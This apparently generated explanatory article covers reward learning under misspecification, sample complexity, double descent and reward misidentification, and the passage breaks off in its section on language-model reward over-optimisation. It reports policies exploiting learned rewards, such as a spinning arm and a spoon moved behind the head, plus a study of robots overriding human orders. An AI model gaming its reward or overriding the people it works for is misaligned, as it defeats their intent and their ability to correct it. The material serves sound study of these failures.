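# Can richer reward models or a growing hypothesis space avoid overfitting to recent human data?

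## What does it mean for a learner's space of objectives to be too small?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they do. It produces a reward function, a rule that gives a stretch of behaviour, such as the path of a robot arm across a kitchen, a number for how well it serves the person. Robotics papers often use the negative of this number and call it a cost. Engineers learn the rule from people because it is easy to get wrong when written by hand. For example, a rule that rewards speed but ignores spills produces an arm that moves fast and spills things. A planner or training algorithm then searches for the behaviour that scores highest under the learned reward function, so errors in that function lead the machine to act wrongly.

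The human data mostly take one of three forms. In a demonstration, the person performs the task herself, often by guiding the robot's arm. In a correction, she pushes the robot off its planned path. In a comparison, she picks the better of two pieces of behaviour or two chatbot answers. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that all three fit a single pattern, in which a person chooses from a set of options and tends to choose one with high reward. For a comparison, the options are the two items. For a demonstration, they are all the paths she could have taken. For a correction, they are all the pushes she could have given, and the learner translates each push into the path that would result. The learner has to assume what the options are for demonstrations and corrections because nobody lists them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption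 can spoil the inference.

### Features, weights and a model of choice

Most robotics work builds the reward from features, which are measured aspects of behaviour such as height above a table or speed. Writing Φ₁(x), Φ₂(x) and so on for the features of a path x, each added up along the path, the linear reward is

R(x) = w₁Φ₁(x) + w₂Φ₂(x) + … + wₙΦₙ(x)

The engineer fixes the features in advance and the learner estimates their weights, w. The hypothesis space is the set of reward functions the learner can represent, here every reward that some choice of weights can produce. This space can be very small. In one set of experiments, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gave a robot arm three features: efficiency of motion, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. Each weight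 could be 0, 0.5 or 1. Rescaling the weight vectors to equal length left 19 distinct ones, so the robot could represent only 19 different human preferences.

To get from a person's choice to the weights, the learner needs a model of how people choose. The usual one treats people as noisily rational: they favour high-reward options but make mistakes, and big mistakes are rarer than small ones. In its Boltzmann form, the probability of choosing option c is

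P(c) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′))

where the sum runs over every available option c′. The number β sets how closely choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best option.

With only two options, A and B, and β absorbed into the scale of the reward, the same formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

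If A scores one point above B, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people pick A about 73% of the time. A lead of three points raises that to 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe Bradley-Terry as the dominant approach to learning from comparisons, including those that developers use to align language models with human preferences. For language models, the reward function, or reward model, is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training it amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory. The hypothesis space is every reward function the network can compute, a far larger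 set than 19 weightings.

Robotics research still uses linear rewards. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) combines them with the Boltzmann model, on the ground that a robot learning during use gets too little data to learn from raw observations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) allows the features to come from an engineer, data or a language model, but it too assumes that the learner starts with a list of candidate features.

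### The push away from the body

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) opens with an example of a missing feature. A robot arm carries an object too close to a person, and she pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has a feature for distance to the table but none for distance to people. Her push also happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot infers that she wants the arm lower and replans the rest of the motion closer to the table.

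The arithmetic behind this is short. After a push, the standard method bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, computes the features of the bent path, and moves the weights in the direction of the difference:

new w = old w + α(Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

where α is a step size. (For costs, the plus becomes a minus.) Suppose the height above the table, added up along the path, falls from 10 to 8, and α is 0.1. The weight on height drops by 0.2, so height now counts against a path and the planner looks for a lower one. Distance to the person appears nowhere in the calculation. The rule has no setting for "this push was about something else": whatever known features the push disturbed, the learner treats as the thing the person meant.

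People often change features by accident. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 participants to correct one aspect of a robot arm's motion at a time: its distance from the table, its distance from the participant, or the angle of the cup it held. They then computed what learners with different feature lists would have inferred from each recorded push. Even when a list lacked the feature the participant meant to correct, the push changed the listed features by amounts too large to ignore. Demonstrations can mislead a learner in the same way. In the 2020 experiments by Bobu and colleagues, 12 people guided the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies. From one starting position, some of their paths also stayed clear of a laptop, and the learner inferred from such paths that the person cared about the laptop.

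A learner's space of objectives is too small, or misspecified, when no objective in it matches what the person wants closely enough. The match only has to be close because every model simplifies. The 2020 paper describes a true cost function that lies far outside what the parameters can express, and it treats a finite feature list as a truncated version of an infinite one.

Several other problems can look like a space of objectives that is too small. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study features that the learner has but that the demonstrations leave open, because the demonstrators did not control them consistently. More demonstrations aimed at an open feature fix that problem, but they cannot supply a missing feature, because feedback only removes or downgrades objectives already in the space. A learner that infers a reward from behaviour, which is called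 inverse reinforcement learning, can also have the wrong model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the real link between what people prefer and what they do is far more complicated than the Boltzmann formula or its rivals, so a learner can have the right reward in its space and still misinterpret the evidence for it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* describes feature lists that include things that do not matter, or that track the right thing at the wrong level, as when a robot avoids the laptop but the owner meant all electronics.

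Even a very large neural network can be misspecified. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each more often than not. To fit these preferences, a Bradley-Terry model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which no function of any size can do. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no set of scores reproduces the data, training on enough comparisons leads to the closest approximation in the model family, giving more weight to the pairs that people compared more often. The learned scores then depend partly on which pairs happened to be compared, which would not be true of a well-specified model with enough data.

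### Why a probability over hypotheses does not help

A natural defence is for the learner to assign a probability to each reward function in its hypothesis space, rather than commit to one, and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. The updated probability of a hypothesis is its prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of that product over all hypotheses in the space.

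That division causes the trouble. Take a learner with two hypotheses about the woman in the kitchen: she wants the arm low over the table, or she wants it far from the laptop. Both start at 50%. She pushes the arm away from her body, an odd push on either account. The table hypothesis gives it a likelihood of 0.002 and the laptop hypothesis 0.00002. Bayes' rule returns

0.5 × 0.002 / (0.5 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.00002) ≈ 0.99

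After one push, the learner is 99% sure of the table hypothesis, even though such a push had only a 1 in 500 chance of happening under that hypothesis. A second push of the same kind raises its confidence to 99.99%. If the space had also contained a third hypothesis, that she wants the arm away from her body, with the same starting probability as the others and a likelihood of 0.4 for the first push, the table hypothesis would have ended at about 0.5% after that push.

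Dividing leaves only the ratio between the likelihoods, so the answer would still be 99% if both were a thousand times smaller. The small denominator, here 0.00101, shows that every hypothesis fits badly, but the division removes this information. Bobu and colleagues propose recovering it by estimating β alongside the weights, as a measure of "situational confidence" that should be low when no hypothesis explains the input.

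Statisticians have long known that if the truth lies at a distance from the model and the prior puts all its probability inside the model, the posterior stays inside the model too, however much data arrive. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) state this formally in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), updating with a false model tends to concentrate the posterior on the best available approximations, which may not be close to the truth on the quantities of interest, so the model needs checking by separate, non-Bayesian means. The posterior can even become confident when the evidence favours neither hypothesis. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example with two equally bad hypotheses. At every sample size, there is a probability above 0.32 that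 chance alone creates a gap in the evidence that grows with the square root of the number of observations, and the posterior then nearly rules out one of the hypotheses.

More data does not help much either. In its review of the field, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that the effect of a bad prior fades as observations accumulate, but the effect of a bad model generally does not.

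### The objection to making the space bigger

The obvious remedy for a space that is too small is to enlarge it. The engineer could start with a richer class of rewards, or let the class grow as people supply data. Bobu and colleagues raise both ideas in the introduction to the 2020 paper and set them aside in a single sentence. They note that even a complex model is not guaranteed to contain everything a person might want, and that a learner that recomputes the best space from human data risks "overfitting to the most recent observations".

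They assert this without testing it. The sentence has no citation, and none of the experiments includes a learner with a richer or growing class. The user study compares two ways of updating weights on a fixed feature list, one of which estimates situational confidence. The closest thing to an argument for the second half is in the 2018 paper's discussion of limitations, which notes that one correction is very little data compared with the range of features that could be missing. That is a sensible reason to doubt that a learner could learn a new feature from a single push, but it doesn't show what a learner could do with fifty.

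Both papers call it "possible, and desirable" to keep increasing the complexity of the robot's model, and they present detecting bad fit as a complement to that work. The 2020 paper suggests switching to a more expressive space whenever confidence is low for every hypothesis, although this requires more data and computation.

The two claims also differ in strength. The coverage claim is almost undeniable, because it is only that coverage is "not guaranteed". A class that misses some wishes may still miss far fewer than the one it replaces. The overfitting claim is an empirical prediction about a procedure, and it may be true of some ways of rebuilding the space and false of others. As worded, it applies to recomputing the space. A rich class that an engineer fixes at the start and trains on all the data has other problems, but it would not obviously overfit to recent data.

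### What "overfitting" covers

In the example of the woman's push and the lowered arm, the learner went wrong because its class of objectives was too small, which is not overfitting in any useful sense. Enlarging the class can fix that error while introducing others, and people use the word "overfitting" for at least three of these errors.

Ordinary overfitting means fitting coincidences in the data, so that predictions fail on new data from the same source. If the kitchen robot has forty features and only a dozen pushes to learn from, it may infer that the person pushing it dislikes the arm's elbow at 37 degrees, because the elbow happened to be there when she pushed. More pushes from the same person in the same kitchen would reveal the mistake, and enough of them would correct it.

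Recency overfitting has a narrower cause, which is that the learner chooses or fits its model on a small, recent part of the data. Suppose the robot has two hundred stored corrections but redesigns its features to suit the last three, which the person gave while a guest sat at the far end of the table. The new model may predict held-out pushes from that evening well but fit the older corrections badly. The older corrections are a fair test only if she still wants what she wanted then, because a model that correctly followed a real change in her preferences (preference drift) would also fit them badly. The 2020 paper assumes in its formal set-up that the person's preferences are consistent, and leaves the case where she changes her mind to later work.

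A misidentified reward can pass both of those tests, predicting held-out preferences well, and still produce bad behaviour once a planner optimises it. Suppose that in every recorded path, staying low over the table also meant staying far from the woman. A reward that counts only height would rank held-out pairs of such paths correctly, whether they were old or recent. But a planner that searches beyond the recorded paths could find one that skims the tabletop and passes right under her chin. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans attribute the problem to machine learning being good at predicting observed signals, which does not ensure that it correctly infers the hidden values behind them. For reward models trained on comparisons, *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends checking downstream behaviour as well as held-out accuracy.

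Current work still uses "overfit" in more than one of these senses. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, write that rewards learned in one environment often "overfit" to how that environment works. But they also prove that unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, so they propose using feedback from different environments to expose rewards that only happened to fit the first one.

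## What does a richer class of reward functions buy, and what does it cost?

A learner that picks a reward function from a fixed class can go wrong in two ways. Even the best member of the class may be wrong: the kitchen robot that had no feature for distance to people would misjudge some paths at any setting of its weights. Learning theorists call this approximation error. Alternatively, the class may contain a good reward function while the data point to a worse one, as when a dozen pushes suggest that a person dislikes a particular elbow angle. This is estimation error. If a reward function's error is the share of new comparisons that it ranks the wrong way round, the two add up:

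error of the chosen reward = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error of the best reward function in the class, and estimation error is the extra error from choosing a different one.

Suppose the best reward that uses three features misranks 20% of the woman's comparisons. A learner with fifty comparisons might choose one that misranks 23%, so its estimation error is 3 points. Now the engineer adds 37 more features, including distance to her body. The best reward in the new class misranks only 5%, but with the same fifty comparisons the learner might choose one that misranks 30%, which is worse than before. With five thousand comparisons the learner might get down to 7%, which no reward in the three-feature class can match. Adding members to a class can't raise its approximation error, which no amount of data can lower. Whether a richer class helps therefore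 depends on how much data the learner has.

### How many comparisons a class needs

A standard calculation shows how fast the need for data grows. Take a class of N reward functions and a set of n comparisons. Each function has a measured error, the share of the n comparisons that it misranks, and a true error, the share it would misrank in an endless supply of comparisons from the same source. For a single function fixed in advance, the measured error is an average of n independent zeros and ones, like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray from its true value:

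P(measured and true error differ by more than e) ≤ 2·exp(−2ne²)

The learner does not fix a function in advance, however. It searches for the one with the lowest measured error, and this search favours functions that happened to do well on these particular comparisons. The learner therefore needs all N measured errors to be accurate at once. The probability that at least one of them strays is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

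P(at least one of the N differs by more than e) ≤ 2N·exp(−2ne²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to d, the risk of failure that the engineer will accept, and solving for n gives

n = ln(2N/d) / (2e²)

With that many comparisons, the probability is at least 1 − d that every measured error lies within e of the true error. In that case, the function with the lowest measured error has a true error at most e above its measured error, and the best function in the class has a measured error at most e above its true error. The estimation error is therefore at most 2e.

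A robot with ten features, whose weights can each take ten levels, has N = 10¹⁰ reward functions to choose from. With e = 0.05 and d = 0.05, ln(2N/d) is about 26.7, and dividing by 0.005 gives about 5,300 comparisons. By the same formula, the robot arm with 19 possible preferences would need about 1,300, so a class half a billion times larger needs only four times as much data. An eleventh feature would multiply N by ten but add only about 460 comparisons. Improving precision requires many more, because halving e quadruples the original 5,300 to over 21,000.

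Making 5,300 comparisons is a lot to ask of one household, since at twenty seconds each they would take about thirty hours. The formula gives far larger totals for neural networks. *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, a set of lecture notes by Sutherland (2025), applies a close variant to a network that takes up 100 megabytes. That is 800 million bits, so the class has 2 to the power of 800 million members. Guaranteeing even a 50% chance of coming within 20 percentage points of the best network would take about 28 billion examples.

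Sutherland also explains why this figure is too high. Two networks that differ by 0.00001 in a single parameter make almost the same errors, but adding up the separate probabilities treats them as unrelated. The formula therefore gives a sufficient number of comparisons, but a learner may need far fewer.

A finer theory counts the different patterns of answers a class of reward functions can give, rather than the functions in it. A linear reward prefers path A to path B when the weighted sum of their feature differences is positive. With k features, the class of linear rewards can produce every possible pattern of answers on some set of k comparisons, but on no larger set. This k is the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, and the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to k/e², even if the weights can take any real value. The class of all conceivable reward functions has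 infinite dimension. For any two paths A and B that the learner has not seen before, some functions in that class fit all the earlier comparisons and prefer A, while others fit them equally well and prefer B, so the learner could not predict anything new.

### Conditions that human data often break

The formula assumes that comparisons are independent. If a person pushes the robot five times during one motion, all because the cup is too close to her face, the five pushes may carry little more information than one. If a robot collects 5,300 corrections over fifty evenings, and those from the same evening are nearly identical, it has closer to fifty independent observations than 5,300.

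The comparisons must also come from the situations in which the robot will use the reward. Measured error is a good guide to errors on new comparisons of the same kind. If people only compared paths across an empty table, the formula gives no guarantee about the reward's accuracy at a table with children around it, even with ten times as many empty-table comparisons.

N also has to count every function the learner could have ended up with. An engineer who looks at the data and then adds features to fit it has searched a larger class than the final feature list suggests. The formula covers only estimation error, so collecting the full 5,300 comparisons does not reduce the error caused by a missing feature.

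### The case for starting rich

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found a strong reason to prefer richer classes, three years before Bobu and colleagues set them aside. The paper simulates a game in which a human gives a robot orders and the robot decides whether to follow them. Each round has ten possible actions, and each action has ten features with random values. The human knows the true weights on the features and orders one of the actions. The robot doesn't know the weights, so it finds those that make all the orders so far, including the current one, most probable. It then takes the action that scores highest under those weights.

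The simulated human is noisily rational. Milli and colleagues divide the reward by a temperature β, whereas the Boltzmann formula given earlier multiplies the reward by β, so their β = 2 corresponds to 0.5 in that formula. At this setting, the human is about 2.7 times as likely to order one action as another worth two points less. Because she often orders something other than the best action, a robot that has learned her weights can do better than one that always obeys. The experiments measure obedience, which is the probability that the robot does what she ordered, and the extra reward that the robot earns compared with always obeying.

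With the correct ten features, the robot earned more reward than one that always obeyed. It obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. Milli and colleagues then changed the robot's feature list but not the human's. A robot that lacked features disobeyed more than it should have, overriding correct orders because it could not represent everything she was weighing. Its extra reward could be negative, meaning she would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. A robot with superfluous features obeyed more than one with the correct list. It still earned extra reward, which eventually rose to the maximum because the robot could represent the true weights by giving the superfluous features weights of zero.

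This difference is why they advise engineers to err towards a more complex model. One of their theorems helps to explain the effect on obedience. The robot can follow an order only if some setting of the weights makes the ordered action the best one, and adding features can make this true of more orders. Suppose there are two features and three actions, with feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action the best, so the robot will never take it, whatever the human says. If a third feature is added that scores 1 for the middle action and 0 for the others, a large enough weight on it makes the middle action the best, and the robot can then follow an order to take it.

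The same mechanism makes overfitting unusually harmless in this game. If the robot has so many features that it can find weights under which every order was the best choice, it simply follows the latest order, and so gets the same reward as a robot designed to obey. A robot arm that plans a whole path from a learned reward has no order to follow, so overfitted weights could send it almost anywhere.

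The simulation also favoured rich models in other ways. It drew new, independent feature values in every round, so the superfluous features were not correlated with the relevant ones, and the robot learned from the same kind of situation it acted in. The formula for n requires these conditions. In a kitchen, however, height above the table and distance from a person often change together. The result is good evidence that missing features do more damage than superfluous ones when data are plentiful and varied, but it doesn't show how well a rich model performs with twenty corrections from a single evening.

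Milli and colleagues also used the theorem to detect missing features. When a robot of this kind has seen only one order, it should follow that order whenever some weights make it the best action. Their robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks, for each order, whether weights fitted to that order alone would have led it to follow the order. If the share of matches is well below one, the robot treats its feature list as probably wrong and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

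The test works only when the robot is missing so many features that no weights on the rest can explain some orders. With ten actions and random feature values, nine features are enough for each action to be the best under some weights, so the test would not detect that a robot lacked just one of the ten features. It also doesn't show which feature is missing.

### Beyond the point of perfect fit

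In the textbook account of the trade-off, error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as a class gets richer. It falls while approximation error is the main problem, then rises as estimation error takes over. Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, even though this account implies that such models would overfit.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to much larger models. In one experiment they trained models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of random features each model could combine. Error on new images followed the U at first, then peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit every training image and was useless as a classifier. With more features the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U.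 This pattern is called double descent because the error falls twice.

This happens because of how the learner chooses among perfect fits. When there are as many features as examples, essentially one perfect fit exists, and it has to bend sharply to match all the noise in the data. With more features there are many, and the procedure that Belkin and colleagues used picks the one with the smallest weights, which tends to be the smoothest. In a small demonstration with ten data points, going from 40 features to 4,000 reduced the overall size of the weights from about 695 to 159 and made the curve visibly smoother.

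In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) report the same pattern in modern networks for images and translation. They place the peak where the number of training examples matches the largest number the training procedure can fit almost perfectly. The peak was highest when some training labels were wrong. More data can also push a model into the peak. For some translation models, training on 4.5 times as many sentences made predictions worse. Both findings matter for reward learning because human feedback is noisy and arrives over time. A robot that added one feature for each new correction and fitted every correction exactly would risk staying near the peak.

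In practice engineers can often avoid the peak. OpenAI employed one of the researchers, and its summary, *Deep double descent*, describes the peak as a feature of networks trained without early stopping (ending training before the fit is perfect) or regularization (penalising complicated solutions). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that these practices may be why double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers compare language models of different sizes. It adds that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity.

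*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that older theory can explain double descent. Double descent also occurs in linear models, and researchers had described it three decades earlier. Beyond the peak in test error, larger models fit the training data about equally well but are simpler, in the sense that they are easier to compress.

The number of comparisons needed can be made to depend on how compressible a reward function is, rather than on the size of the class. The derivation above gave each of the N functions an equal share of the acceptable risk d. The engineer can instead decide, before seeing the data, to give larger shares to simpler functions. If a function that takes b bits to write down in an agreed code gets a share of d/2ᵇ, then b·ln 2 replaces ln N in the formula. With e and d at 0.05, the measured error of a reward that takes 30 bits to describe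 is reliable after about 4,900 comparisons, no matter how many more complicated rewards the class contains. A learner can therefore use a rich class without needing far more data if it favors simple functions and a simple one fits. This advantage disappears if the person's wishes take a million bits to describe.

### Few data from few situations

How can a model fit noise exactly and still predict well? Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out the conditions for linear models that choose the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Such a model can hide noise in directions that barely affect its predictions, where a direction is a combination of features. Up to constant factors, the harm done by noise is

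noise variance × (k/n + n/R)

where n is the number of examples, k is the number of directions that matter for prediction, and R is roughly the number of directions that don't. With 1,000 examples, 10 important directions and 100,000 unimportant ones, the bracket comes to 0.02, so the harm is slight. With only 2,000 unimportant directions it comes to 0.51. The unimportant directions must also contribute little variation in total, or the model will distort the pattern that it is supposed to learn.

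Reward learning meets these conditions only in part. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the linear model can express the true relationship. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that when the model can't express it, a perfect fit to noise is generally not harmless, even if the features are otherwise ideal. A learner with a missing feature usually can't express the true relationship. Learning from comparisons is also a classification problem, and according to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), the theory is far less developed for classification than for regression. Bartlett and colleagues say that their results don't apply directly to deep networks.

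A more basic limit is that a preference for small weights can smooth over noise but can't supply information that the data lack. Belkin and colleagues measured success on new examples from the same source as the training data, and the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues also covers only such examples. On the recorded paths in the earlier example, staying low over the table also meant staying far from the woman. If the two features change by equal amounts and she cares only about distance, with a weight of 1, then any two weights that add up to 1 fit her choices equally well. The smallest such pair is 0.5 and 0.5. If the engineer adds eight more features that also move in step, each of the ten gets a weight of 0.1. Predictions for paths like the recorded ones remain perfect. But if the arm moves closer to her while the other nine features stay the same, the learned reward drops by only a tenth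 of what it should. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't change the weights, but a few paths on which distance varied separately would reveal the right one.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty for neural networks that learn a reward directly from raw measurements of the robot and its surroundings. If a person demonstrates how to keep a cup away from a laptop, such a network could also learn a reward for keeping the cup upright or for following curved paths. Ruling these out requires a large and varied set of demonstrations. A short list of well-chosen features removes most of the alternatives in advance, so the reward can be learned from little data.

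Bobu and colleagues point out that the short list of features also limits what the robot can learn, whether it combines them with a weighted sum or a neural network. If two paths have identical features, every function of those features gives them the same score. A billion-parameter network that receives only height and distance to the laptop still cannot detect whether the arm is passing under someone's chin.

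## Why can a large reward model predict preferences well and still be wrong?

Suppose the kitchen robot does measure the distance to the woman's body, along with everything else she cares about. Its reward model is a network large enough to represent her true reward, and after many comparisons it ranks 98% of new pairs correctly. The arm can still misbehave badly, because many reward functions rank the recorded paths the same way, and a planner that searches beyond those paths tends to find one that the learned reward overrates.

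A reward model can rank most pairs of paths correctly and still be badly wrong about which path is best. Suppose the learned reward scores 999 of 1,000 possible paths correctly but gives the remaining one, a terrible path, the highest score. Only 0.2% of random pairs include the terrible path, so the reward ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly, yet a planner that maximizes this reward will choose the terrible path every time.

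### What unlimited data would leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible when a learner has unlimited data of a given kind. Early algorithms for learning from demonstrations, such as Ng and Russell's (2000), assume that the demonstrator behaves optimally. A reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any such demonstration, and so does the true reward multiplied by any positive number. Even demonstrations of every optimal action in every situation show only which actions are best, not whether the second-best action is slightly worse or disastrous.

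A noisily rational demonstrator reveals more, because she makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Skalse and colleagues show that two kinds of change to her reward would still leave her behaviour the same. One is potential shaping, which adds to the reward for each step from a situation s to a situation s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ gives each situation any number at all, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Along a path, the bonus for entering each situation cancels the charge for leaving it. What remains depends only on the starting point, which all the options share, so this change is harmless.

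A change in the probabilities of an action's outcomes can mislead a robot that learned its reward from demonstrations. The demonstrator's choices depend on an action's average reward, so they don't reveal the reward for each outcome. Say a fast route across the kitchen spills the coffee half the time, and the demonstrator values a safe arrival at 10 and a spill at −10. The route is worth 0 on average. If a learner swaps the two numbers, the average is still 0 and the reward fits the demonstrations just as well. Then someone puts a lid on the cup, which cuts spills to one in ten. The route is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the demonstrator, but −8 under the learned reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward can fit the old demonstrations perfectly and still give any value in the new environment to an action whose outcome probabilities have changed. The proof requires that rewards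 can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action.

Comparisons do better in theory. If a person compares every possible fragment of behaviour, and her mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, unlimited answers determine the reward of every step that can occur. How often she picks the worse option shows how much worse it is. A person who never makes mistakes reveals less, because her answers show only the order of the options.

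For a robot that stays in one environment, most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because the rewards compatible with the data share the same best behaviour. But these results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose. A real data set covers only the recorded paths, and the learner's inductive biases determine the reward everywhere else. The data constrain a richer class of reward functions less on those other paths, because the class contains more functions that agree on the recorded paths and differ elsewhere.

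### Three accurate reward models that failed

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this failure in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to label comparisons and judge the results but hid from the learner.

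They first trained a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, on the true reward. They then recorded 324 paths from this policy, varying the share of its actions that were random from none to all, so that the paths ranged from excellent to useless. Pairing every path with every other gave 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 comparisons. A small neural network learned a reward from these, and they used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to train a new policy to maximise that reward.

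| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The networks ranked new pairs about as well as the pairs they had trained on, so they had not overfitted in the ordinary sense. The trial-and-error training had not failed either, since each learned reward scored the poor policy trained on it higher than the good policy. In Feeding, the learned reward gave the poor policy 277 and the good one 124, while the true reward gave them −27 and 129.

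In Reacher, the new policy folded the arm and spun it fast. The learned reward correctly ranked recorded paths with a folded arm below those that reached the target. But in the recorded data, higher joint speeds went with slightly higher rewards, and the network had learned to add a little reward for speed. Suppose it added 0.05 points per unit of speed. If recorded speeds differed by 2 units, this would shift scores by only 0.1 and change few rankings. An arm spinning at 200 units would gain 10 points, which could easily make up for missing the target.

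The Feeding error is even simpler. Let x be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, in centimetres, and suppose the true reward is −|x|. Almost all the recorded paths approached from the front, where x is positive and −|x| equals −x, so a learned reward of −x ranks those paths perfectly. But when the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20, which is higher than the 0 for reaching the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In Itch Scratching, the policy made a similar error and also turned the last section of the arm in circles near the itch.

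The objection by Bobu and colleagues doesn't cover these failures. The networks received all the information that the true reward used, and the learner gave recent observations no special weight because it used all its data at once.

The number of comparisons overstates the evidence, because all 52,326 came from 324 paths and so are far from independent. Adding paths of the same kind helped some tasks much more than others. Between the smallest data set (780 pairs) and the largest, success rose from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching.

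### Irrelevant inputs and larger networks

The true reward in Reacher depends on the distance between the arm's tip and the target, and on the effort of the motors. The network also received eight inputs that didn't affect this reward, including the joint speeds. When Tien and colleagues removed all eight, the policy performed much better. Its performance fell almost linearly with how many they left in.

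Superfluous features did little harm in the simulation by Milli and colleagues because they were uncorrelated with the relevant ones, and the robot chose among actions like those it had learned from, so a small error in a weight could only have a small effect. In Reacher, by contrast, speed and reward were correlated in the recorded paths, and the arm could move far faster than in any of them. Superfluous features are therefore fairly safe when they vary independently of the relevant ones in the data and the planner can't push them far beyond their recorded values.

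Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in Feeding, because the main error involved the spoon's position, which is relevant. When information about the food was hidden, which is also relevant, the learned reward produced a robot that brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy with the same restricted view but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot could feed someone without seeing the food, but the reward model needed that information to learn what the person wanted.

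Labelling mistakes also did more damage than test accuracy suggested. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. In one experiment, simulated users mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, and a larger data set with the same share of mistakes made the policy worse.

The paper's abstract lists irrelevant inputs, noisy preferences and missing information as factors that can aggravate the problem. It omits the size of the reward model because, as the appendix shows, size had no consistent effect. Performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest data set. In Reacher with the same number of pairs, a larger network did better than the smallest, but a still larger one did worse than the smallest. With 780 pairs, larger networks tended to do worse and held-out accuracy also tended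 to fall, as in ordinary overfitting.

In the appendix, Tien and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger reward network by measuring how far each was from the true reward. They used a distance called EPIC, which ignores differences that can't affect the best behaviour. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the situations in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the situations that arose when a policy maximised the learned reward (0.707 against 0.598). The experiments show that a larger network doesn't reliably prevent misidentification, but they don't show that size generally causes it, because this is one pair of networks and the Feeding result points the other way.

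### Over-optimisation in language models

A language model can exploit its reward model in the same way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised answers against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

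One method they used was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

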